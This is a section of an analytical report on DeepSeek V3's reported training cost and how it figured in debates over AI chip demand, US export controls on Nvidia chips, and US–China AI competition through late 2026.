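Microsoft and Meta reported their earnings two days after the crash. Both repeated their plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, according to the newsletter Blockworks. According to Barchart's *Nvidia Stock Investors Just Got Good News From Meta Platforms and Microsoft*, Nadella told analysts that software improvements typically made each generation of models more than ten times better value to run, which suggests Microsoft was used to savings on DeepSeek's scale.

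Alphabet and Amazon followed in early February with plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion. With $80 billion from Microsoft for its financial year ending in June and up to $65 billion from Meta, the four companies' plans totaled about $320 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That totals as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

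Chip sales and token use rose too. The table combines Taboga's figures with the results that Nvidia published on 17 November 2026.

| | Early 2025 | A year later | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue | $44 billion (to April 2025) | $82 billion (to April 2026) | $115.8 billion (to October 2026) |
| Tokens used per week on OpenRouter | 0.53 trillion (January 2025) | 7.49 trillion (January 2026) | 58 trillion (July 2026) |
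| Of these, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 0.34 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 13.19 trillion |

Data centres accounted for 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. Closed models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 64% to 23%, but their use grew almost fortyfold, so cheap open models did not shrink the market for expensive ones.

OpenRouter's 109-fold growth overstates the growth of AI use, because some of it came from customers who had previously bought tokens elsewhere. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of chip demand, since a small model needs far less computing per token than a large one. Demirer and colleagues cite a broader estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which found that businesses' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. That growth is slower, but it is measured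 in dollars, as the elasticity condition requires.

### Did efficiency cause the rise?

The forecast that demand for chips would fall was wrong. The narrower claim that companies had planned to buy too many was also wrong, at least as a prediction of what they would do, since in 2025 the four largest buyers spent about $90 billion more than planned. This doesn't settle whether all that spending was wise.

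This doesn't show that Nadella's explanation was right. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that DeepSeek's low prices led to "an explosion of demand" and calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, but it doesn't test whether demand would have grown anyway. Taboga also calls Nvidia's growth an example of the paradox, but says that reasoning models and agents now make each task take more tokens.

The formula shows why we can't infer from total spending whether efficiency raised or lowered chip sales. Suppose costs fall tenfold and the elasticity is 1.5. Spending then rises to 3.2 times its old level, entirely because of efficiency. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5, but better models lead people to want ten times as much AI at any given price. Efficiency alone would cut spending to 0.32 of its old level, but the extra demand multiplies that by ten, so spending again rises to 3.2 times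 its old level. Nvidia's accounts would look the same in both cases, although efficiency reduced chip sales in the second.

Agents are the most obvious source of such extra demand. An agent is a program that completes a long task by calling a model repeatedly, so one request can use far more tokens than a conversation. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that falling token prices change the demand curve by encouraging companies to adopt more complex agents. On that view, efficiency explains some of the extra demand, because many agents would be too expensive to run at 2023 prices. But agents also need models good enough to finish the work, which lower prices don't provide.

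Abundant finance may also explain the demand for chips. Meta announced its $65 billion budget and Stargate's backers announced their $500 billion plan before the crash, so DeepSeek's sudden fame can't explain either. Companies also buy chips before earning the revenue they hope the chips will bring, so Nvidia's sales partly reflect what its customers and their investors expect. Those expectations can be wrong, as they were for much of the computing industry in 2000.

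The timing of OpenRouter's growth isn't clear evidence that R1 caused it either. Use rose 14-fold in the year after R1's release, then grew even faster, rising almost eightfold in the next six months. If R1's price had been the main cause, growth should probably have slowed as its effect wore off. Later cheap models may have sustained the growth, since about 83% of the increase in those six months went to models other than the four American developers' closed ones. That is decent evidence that price affects which model people choose, but much weaker evidence about how much AI they use in total.

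Epoch AI's historical argument has the same limitation. Over the previous decade, algorithms became much more efficient while spending on AI computing rose more than a thousandfold. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but spending could have risen for other reasons. Most likely, efficiency made some of the growth after 2025 affordable, while better models, agents and willing investors drove much of it. The available estimates give little support to the claim that lower prices alone would have increased chip sales.

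Nvidia's share price does not settle the argument. It stood at about $142 on 25 November 2026, almost exactly where it had been before the DeepSeek crash, but it was responding to other events that month. Jensen Huang left as chief executive on 12 November, and five days later the company reported results that beat expectations (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). News on 23 November that Huang was returning, on President Trump's orders, added almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value that day. The shares then fell by more than 8% on the 25th. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen*, also mentions worries about inflation, tariffs and tighter AI rules after the midterm elections.

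At $142, Nvidia's shares traded at about 13 times its annualized earnings for the latest quarter. Reuters put the ratio at 56 in January 2025, when the company earned much less. Investors in November 2026 may have doubted that chip sales would last, or wanted a discount because of the company's leadership turmoil.

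## What did the figure do to the debate on chip export controls?

Within days of the crash, commentators argued that if good models needed far fewer chips, restricting China's supply might achieve much less than Washington had hoped. Supporters of the restrictions answered just as quickly. Both sides discussed the V3 figure, but it hardly appears in the official documents behind the policy changes of the next two years.

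### The rules in January 2025

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes the export controls, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Government sources told Allen, who testified to the House Science Committee in April 2025, that officials expected the rules to leave Chinese customers with the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a better chip within the limits.

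But Nvidia could modify chips it already made. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the links without reducing the processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was likewise a slowed version of the H100. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not block these chips until October 2023. In the intervening year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion.

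According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from CSIS, the think tank where Allen works, BIS made the change because the chips still on sale let Chinese companies train models in much the same way as companies with the best chips. The new limits covered processing power and "performance density", or processing power relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much weaker for training but good at running finished models.

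The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last week, to stop Chinese companies from getting chips or computing power through other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners needed no licences, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect refusals. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

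| Nvidia chip | When a company in China could lawfully buy it |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until the 2022 controls |
| H100 | Never |
| A800 and H800 | From their release until October 2023 |
| H20 | From its release in 2024, and still in January 2025 |

DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024, more than a year after the H800 ban, but on chips it could have bought legally before the ban. Its cost table is therefore evidence about what a Chinese company could do with chips that the first export controls allowed.

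### Did the controls backfire?

Two days after the crash, John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI but "may actually be accelerating it". Chinese engineers with limited computing power were learning to use it more efficiently, while American chipmakers were losing sales. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* questions the assumption that spending heavily on Nvidia chips had given American companies a decisive lead.

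V3's design gives this argument some support. DeepSeek worked hard to reduce traffic over the H800's slow links and hide the delays. Allen cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who thought these methods were strong evidence that DeepSeek really had used H800s. A company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to develop such methods. Once DeepSeek had them, it could also use them on any chips it bought later.

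The small size of the run is an even better argument that controls can't stop a determined developer. Training V3 took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight networks that smuggled H100s into China, and Allen reports that each network gave evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. Even at $40,000 a chip, $100 million buys 2,500 chips, more than V3's training run used.

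Sanderson and colleagues also used V3's GPU hours to argue that even very effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress in the countries they target. They distinguished techniques that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. In their experiments on very small models, techniques of the first kind together cut the computing needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Chip controls can do little to prevent such gains. But the researchers put mixtures of experts, the source of most of V3's computing savings over Llama 3.1 405B, in the second group, and they said controls may well slow progress of that kind.

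The claim that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency is harder to defend. Amodei denied that they were the main factor, pointing to DeepSeek's fairly large number of chips and very talented engineers. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang went further and suggested that DeepSeek had become efficient because it once had plenty of computing power. Finding techniques that save chips takes many experiments, which also require chips. DeepSeek's parent had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls existed.

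The slow links can explain DeepSeek's work on communication between chips, but not the mixture-of-experts design, which saved far more computing. Google, which had no shortage of chips, had already published that idea. The controls probably influenced how DeepSeek engineered V3, without being the main reason it was cheap.

### Would more efficient models make chips more valuable?

Amodei accepted DeepSeek's reported cost but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that it made the controls "more existentially important than they were a week ago".

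Amodei's argument for export controls builds on his view that developers spend any savings on smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have the chips, but China would have enough only if it could import them, because its own chips would not be competitive any time soon. If China could import them, both countries would have extremely powerful AI, and China might direct more of it to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead at least for a while, and might extend their lead by using AI to build better AI. Amodei therefore wanted the US to enforce the controls better and to ban exports of Nvidia's H20 chip too.

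Amodei argued that DeepSeek's own chips showed the controls were adapting. According to SemiAnalysis, they were a mixture of H800s bought before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that must have been smuggled. Without controls, Amodei argued, DeepSeek would have had only top-of-the-line H100s. He also thought smuggling would be much harder at the scale that mattered, because a company might hide $1 billion of purchases but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

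Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to call the export controls a failure, because real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023. Chinese companies were still running data centres built before then, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their data centres. They wrote that people "should be very glad" DeepSeek had only about 2,000 H800s for V3 and not 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

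Heim developed the point with Konstantin Pilz in Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*. They estimated that better algorithms halve training costs about every eight months, and that a final training run for a model as good as GPT-4 should by then have cost around $3 million. By that estimate, V3's $5.6 million was not unusually low, though V3 was also better than the original GPT-4. They recommended strengthening the controls. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also starts from the $5.6 million figure and calls for smarter rather than weaker controls.

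Many commentators had claimed that DeepSeek's efficiency proved the controls had failed, and that good AI didn't need huge numbers of advanced American chips. Allen told the committee that there was "some merit to aspects of the first claim", but that the second was wrong. The government had left the H800 on sale for a year, and Congress had given BIS far too little money and staff to catch smugglers. One smuggling operation copied the serial numbers of servers it had already sent to China and put them on other servers before an inspection.

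Allen was more worried about Chinese chipmaking than about DeepSeek. His industry sources said that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, expected to have the capacity to process 50,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month by the end of 2025. That capacity would be enough to make millions of Huawei's Ascend AI chips a year if SMIC used it for nothing else, which Allen thought unlikely. If China could make enough good chips itself, a ban on exporting Nvidia's chips there would matter much less.

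Much of the disagreement is about whether the controls are meant to preserve a lead or to prevent a particular capability. Suppose American developers have 500,000 chips and Chinese developers have 50,000. A new method that makes every chip four times as useful leaves the ratio at ten to one, and China loses four times as much training as before for each chip it can't buy. If the goal is to preserve the lead, greater efficiency strengthens the case for controls.

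If export controls are meant to keep China from building a model with a specific dangerous ability, a control that works now could soon fail. If such a model takes 50,000 chips today and efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guessed, the same model would need 12,500 chips in a year and about 3,100 in two.

Heim and Huang accepted that the cost of a given ability was falling and that large clusters could now train better models. They called the first the "access effect" and the second the "performance effect". They concluded that capabilities would spread whatever the US did, that export controls delayed this, and that governments should use the time to prepare defences.

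### Does one training run matter?

Some supporters of the controls thought the V3 figure was irrelevant. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls DeepSeek "a single data point in a much larger competition" and argues that the important question is whether China can sustain a whole AI industry that keeps producing leading models. According to *Analysts debate export-control strategy* (2025), from the digest chatainews, Dean Ball similarly argued at Lawfare that the strategy was meant to deny China a computing ecosystem rather than to prevent any single good model.

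No plausible control could have stopped every purchase the size of V3's cluster. The cluster would have cost about $55 million at the roughly $27,000 per GPU that SemiAnalysis's totals imply. That is 0.6% of what Nvidia sold to China in the year when the H800 was legal.

Serving users takes many more chips. Heim and Huang put deployment at 60% to 80% of AI companies' computing, even before reasoning models increased the computing needed for each answer. Models in use also generate training data for their successors. V3's cost table covers neither use. A country short of chips could therefore produce an excellent model and still struggle to offer it to hundreds of millions of people, or to improve it quickly.

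The claim that the controls were never aimed at training runs is open to doubt. BIS tightened them in 2023 because China could still buy chips capable of nearly cutting-edge training. If the 2022 rules had worked as officials expected, V3 would have been much harder to train. Nvidia rated the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If DeepSeek had used V100s and achieved 35% of that rate, the same share it achieved of the H800's 16-bit peak, pre-training V3 would have taken about 21 million GPU hours instead of 2.7 million. That would have meant almost 14 months on 2,048 chips, and the V100's smaller memory would have slowed training further.

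The policy is also hard to judge if no single model counts as evidence that it has failed. Supporters would need to name some other result that would count, such as a certain number of advanced chips in China or a certain gap between the two countries' best models. Amodei did make a prediction that can be checked. He said the controls would put the next generation of American clusters much further ahead of DeepSeek's.

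### Liang on money and chips

The best-known evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek came from its founder, Liang. In an interview that ChinaTalk published in English in November 2024, a month before V3's release, he said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

People with very different views have quoted Liang's complaint about the embargo. Heim and Huang took it as proof that the shortage was real, while Sanderson and colleagues quoted another translation in a paper arguing that hardware controls have limits. The complaint is good evidence that Liang wanted more chips than he could get, but it doesn't show how much better V3 would have been with them. Liang also had a reason to complain because he was subject to the embargo.

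Heim and Huang also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power to match foreign results, and described this as a fourfold "compute disadvantage". But Liang was talking about efficiency, and said that DeepSeek needed twice the computing for the same result and got half as much out of its data. A company could close that gap with better methods, without extra chips, and DeepSeek closed at least some of it with V3 a few months later.

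### DeepSeek's later chip problems

Events at DeepSeek over the next two years further supported Liang's complaint. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates reporting by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, whose sources said that DeepSeek had a "relatively serious" training failure in mid-2025. The company was then adapting its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend, which the sources gave as one reason for V4's delay, along with internal disagreements. ChinaTalk thought the attempt to use Chinese chips had probably caused the failure and set DeepSeek back by months.

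The accounts are anonymous, and American controls were only part of the cause. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was under more pressure than any other Chinese developer to prove that domestic chips worked. Its rivals used smuggled Nvidia chips or rented Nvidia chips abroad. So DeepSeek suffered partly because its fame had made it a national symbol.

ChinaTalk judged that DeepSeek ended up training V4 on Nvidia chips, though DeepSeek designed the model to run on Huawei's as well. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it warned that a shortage of advanced computing limited how many requests the larger model could handle. It expected to cut the price a lot once Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems later in the year. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equated to one week of American production after adjusting for quality.

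Heim and Huang had predicted that controls would limit serving models more than training any one of them. The strongest evidence for this is that DeepSeek could train V4 but could not serve it as widely or cheaply as it wanted. Money had also become a problem by then. DeepSeek began looking for outside investors that April, and 36Kr's sources said it postponed training on images because it was short of both computing power and cash.

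But Chinese developers hadn't obviously fallen further behind. Amodei had judged V3's performance close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was only 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models, although ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then came third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, almost three years after the October 2023 rules. If those rules were going to open a wide gap between the two countries' best models, it should probably have started to show by then.

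Smuggling may be one reason it didn't. Allen's industry sources dated large-scale H100 smuggling to early 2024, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that it included Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Probing DeepSeek’s Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* (2025) also covers arrests in Singapore over chips that allegedly went to DeepSeek. Dmitri Alperovitch told a House committee that China was getting advanced American AI technology through both legal and illegal channels (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026).

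Villasenor's side can argue that controls which leak this badly mostly punish honest sellers, while Amodei's side can cite the same leaks as evidence of how much China needs American chips and call for better enforcement. Choosing between these policies would require knowing how many chips got through and what proper enforcement would cost, and the V3 figure doesn't help establish either.

### What the official texts cite

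On 29 January, two days after the crash, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a panel on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, asked him to consider restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and requiring strict licences for countries such as Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, although most of the chips went elsewhere.

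Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi based their argument on DeepSeek's chips. They wrote that its new model had made extensive use of the H20 and the H800, and quoted Liang's remark about the embargo. A footnote cites the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* only for the type of chip, and the letter does not mention the training cost, which is in the same report. The H20 claim looks wrong, or at least unsupported. They cited Heim's article for it, but the version in ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek training on H800s and mentions the H20 only as a chip that China could still buy.

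In the next few weeks, members of Congress introduced bills that did not depend on what V3 had cost. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all trade with China in AI technology, and House members of both parties proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia disclosed this six days later and expected a charge of $5.5 billion (Huot-Marchand, 2025, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*). According to Nvidia's stock-market filing, the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The filing doesn't mention DeepSeek. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had asked for this restriction ten weeks earlier, citing DeepSeek as an example. The model may therefore have influenced the decision, but the stated reason provides no evidence that it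 did.

The House Select Committee on the CCP published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), on 16 April. In the summary, the committee accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, manipulating answers, copying American models and using tens of thousands of restricted chips. It recommends expanding the export controls and enforcing them better. The summary does not mention the training cost. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia's chief executive that day about DeepSeek's possible use of the company's chips, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

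Journalists brought the training-cost figure back into the debate. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* contrasts a $6 million figure, which it wrongly assigns to R1, with the committee's finding that High-Flyer had invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek. It also quotes the committee's warning that China could still innovate rapidly despite American efforts to stop it. Although the committee strongly supported the controls, it wanted the government to prepare for the possibility that they would fail, and so accepted part of the case against relying on them.

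The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that sales could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Congressional Research Service describes the approval as part of a period of trade talks in which the US also lifted restrictions on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued publicly that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

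Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July. He warned that large numbers of H20s could help China develop more powerful models and give them away, as DeepSeek had done with R1. By then, the argument rested on R1's quality and free availability. He proposed a moving limit that would allow only chips slightly better than China's own.

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 has more memory than the H100, which had never been legal to export to China, and the same processing power. Trump's stated reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and he did not mention DeepSeek.

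### The letter that used the figure

V3's GPU hours did not appear in a prominent policy document until January 2026, 13 months after DeepSeek published them. The document was a letter to Lutnick dated 28 January, which Moolenaar wrote for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). Commerce had just required exporters of H200s to certify that the chips would not serve military users, and Moolenaar argued for enforcing that rule strictly, even if doing so stopped all H200 exports to China.

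Moolenaar, who had obtained documents from Nvidia, wrote that its engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-leading performance from H800s and so undermined the controls. As evidence, he quoted Nvidia's "internal reporting" that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", and credited an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware".

Nvidia's staff evidently copied both phrases word for word from the public *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in which DeepSeek described its own work. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* repeats the passage as a finding from Nvidia's records. The documents may contain better evidence of technical help, but these quotations don't show that Nvidia caused the saving. Moolenaar also presented them as proof that Nvidia helped improve R1, although the hours are for V3.

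His other argument did not depend on the training cost figure. Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, and Chinese military bodies later adopted DeepSeek's models. If Nvidia couldn't foresee that, he argued, exporters' promises about who would use the H200 offered little assurance.

| Date | Text | Position on chips | What it mentions about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | Committee's letter to Waltz | Restrict the H20 | Chips and capability |
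| 9 April 2025 | H20 licence requirement, as disclosed by Nvidia | Restrict the H20 | Nothing |
| 16 April 2025 | Summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* | Expand the controls | Chips, copying of American models, data |
| 18 July 2025 | Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick | Limit sales of the H20 and similar chips | R1's capability and free release |
| August 2025 | H20 approvals | Allow sales for a 15% share | No published rule |
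| 8 December 2025 | Trump's H200 announcement | Allow sales for a 25% share | Nothing |
| 28 January 2026 | Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick | Enforce the H200 rule strictly | V3's GPU hours, chips, capability, military use |

The texts that tightened or loosened the controls don't rely on the $5.6 million figure, and the one letter that uses V3's GPU hours came from a committee that already wanted stricter rules. Officials don't always write down what influenced them, though, and some who drafted these texts had surely heard of the figure. It may have helped make DeepSeek seem worth investigating. DeepSeek's disclosure that it had used H800s had a clearer effect than the figure, because it gave Congress an example of a chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the rules.

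### Chip sales in late 2026

Permission to sell the H200 did not lead to large exports at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July 2026 that exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that this included exports to Hong Kong.

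China had also become an obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under import licences that the Chinese government granted case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A total of 100,000 H200s is almost 50 times the number of chips in V3's cluster, and at the speed V3's chips achieved, they could repeat its pre-training in about 27 hours.

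By November the argument was about whether the US government was checking buyers properly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times found that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers.

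## How was the figure used in talk of a race between the United States and China?

Chip controls were one part of a wider argument about whether China was overtaking the United States in AI. American politicians and executives often brought DeepSeek into that argument between January and March 2025, but few of the best-known ones cited the $5.6 million figure. They instead talked about R1's quality, low price or Chinese origin, and mostly recommended policies they already supported.

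### What American leaders said

On 26 January, the day before Nvidia's shares crashed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the US government responded by spending heavily on science and rockets. Andreessen's post did not mention the training cost or any policy. The comparison was loose, because the United States had not launched a satellite before Sputnik, whereas R1 roughly matched a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier.

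Five days later, Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm a16z, called for a policy of open models and light regulation in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). His argument relied on cost, since he predicted that much cheaper AI would lead to an explosion of new applications, but he admitted that it was hard to confirm how much DeepSeek had spent.

Rampell also blamed President Biden's 2023 executive order for trying to limit computing and ban open models. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it did not ban such runs or open models. V3's pre-training took about a thirtieth of that many operations, so an American company could have trained and released the same model without reporting the run.

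When a16z did cite the figure, it wrongly attributed V3's cost to R1. Sinofsky and Casado (2025), introducing a discussion for the firm on 6 February, listed "an alleged $5.6m cost" among R1's attractions.

In a post on 24 January, quoted by Hetzner, Neal Khosla, an American health-technology executive whose father was an early investor in OpenAI, accused DeepSeek of faking the low cost to justify low prices and make American AI unprofitable. The arithmetic behind V3's reported cost makes a large understatement unlikely. The plan would also have been strange, since DeepSeek gave the weights away and any American company could sell access to the same model.

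President Trump emphasized cost more than any other politician. Speaking to House Republicans in Miami on the evening of the crash, he said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a "much less expensive method" of AI, according to the official transcript (govinfo, 2025). He called this "a positive" because American companies would use the method too and get the same result for less money, but added that nobody really knew whether it was true. He also called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries". Meyer (2025) and Nolan (2025) put that phrase near the top of their reports for Fortune, though Nolan also reported that Trump saw the lower cost as a positive.

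Trump treated DeepSeek's efficiency as a method that anyone can copy, so that a Chinese advance also helps American companies. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a harder line at the same event, judging by the headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). Trump proposed freeing technology companies from regulation in response, and pointed out that he had revoked Biden's AI rules the week before. In the same speech he promised tariffs on foreign-made chips, which would make computing more expensive for American developers.

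Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that night. He called R1 impressive, "particularly around what they're able to deliver for the price", and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, according to NDTV (2025). He was referring to the price users pay, not the cost of training. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported his conclusion that computing power mattered more than ever because the world would want to use a lot of AI. In his posts, he welcomed a new competitor and did not dwell on its nationality.

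At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that authoritarian regimes subsidised and exported "cheap tech", and that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a transcript of the speech, shows that his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. Space War printed the remark beside a reminder of DeepSeek's low budget, and many listeners probably made the same connection. Vance wanted less regulation, American-made chips for the most powerful systems, and better protection of American technology from theft. His warning contrasted with the president's description of cheap Chinese AI as a saving about two weeks earlier.

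OpenAI's tone had changed by 13 March, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, answered a White House request for input on an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities" but as a gauge of competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but gave no evidence for either claim in that passage. DeepSeek's known funding at the time came from High-Flyer.

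Lehane's argument about DeepSeek did not depend on the V3 figure. He described falling costs as normal and estimated that a given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper to use every year. He wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, let developers train on copyrighted material, build more infrastructure, and promote American AI abroad. He also suggested a possible ban on Chinese equipment, and on models that create privacy and security risks, in allied countries' data centres.

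According to The Decoder, Anthropic's response to the same request focused instead on R1's tendency to give out information about biological weapons.

| Speaker | What the speaker relied on | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 26 January | R1's capability and Chinese origin | Nothing specific, though his firm soon asked for open models and light regulation |
| Trump, 27 January | Low cost, if true, and Chinese origin | Less regulation and more determined competition |
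| Altman, 27 January | R1's quality for its price | More computing power |
| Vance, 11 February | Authoritarian origin, with cheapness as a warning | Less regulation, protection of chips, and allies who avoid such suppliers |
| Lehane, 13 March | Chinese origin and a shrinking American lead | Federal override of state laws, access to training data, infrastructure |

### How China presented DeepSeek

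On 20 January, the day of R1's release and Trump's inauguration, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business leaders for comments on a government report. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) noted that some commentators suspected DeepSeek had timed R1 to embarrass the new president. They also gave a more ordinary explanation, that Chinese companies wanted to finish their work before the Lunar New Year holiday.

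On 17 February Liang joined the heads of China's largest private companies at a meeting with Xi Jinping, though DeepSeek had perhaps 150 employees. The invitation is good evidence that the leadership wanted to be seen with the company, but it doesn't show that the state had funded or directed V3.

Public enthusiasm in China had begun by January, when Feng Ji, whose studio made the hit video game Black Myth: Wukong, described DeepSeek as an achievement that could affect the nation's destiny. When Australia and other countries restricted the app, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and said it never required companies to collect data illegally.

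CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported Lehane's hostile letter as an acknowledgement by OpenAI that the American lead was shrinking, and presented the letter's security warnings as allegations. OpenAI had exaggerated the threat, or at least emphasised it, to win help from Washington, and Chinese state media could therefore quote the letter as praise.

Liang had talked more about originality than about cost. In a 2024 interview with 36Kr, he said China should gradually contribute to innovation and stop freeriding on others. He also said DeepSeek had been surprised when its V2 model set off a price war, in which Alibaba and Baidu cut some prices by more than 95%. DeepSeek's low prices therefore hurt Chinese rivals months before most Americans noticed the company, which is another reason to doubt Khosla's theory of economic warfare.

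Becoming a national symbol had disadvantages for DeepSeek. The company faced pressure to use Huawei's chips, and The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

The attention to DeepSeek's training cost also obscured better evidence of China's strength, which was that it had several competent developers. Mercer and colleagues list several other Chinese models from the same weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, on the same day as R1 and reported similar performance. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro reportedly beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at a fiftieth of the price, and iFlytek said it had trained a reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware. None of these releases caused much alarm in Washington.

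### India and other countries

In India, politicians cited the V3 figure as encouragement. On a visit in 2023, Sam Altman had said it was hopeless for a small team with $10 million to compete with OpenAI in training foundation models. In late January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, answered critics who thought the government's AI budget of about $1.2 billion was too small by saying that DeepSeek had built a powerful model for about $5.5 million. Days later he announced that India would develop its own model. When Altman returned in February, Vaishnaw compared the plan to India's low-cost moon mission.

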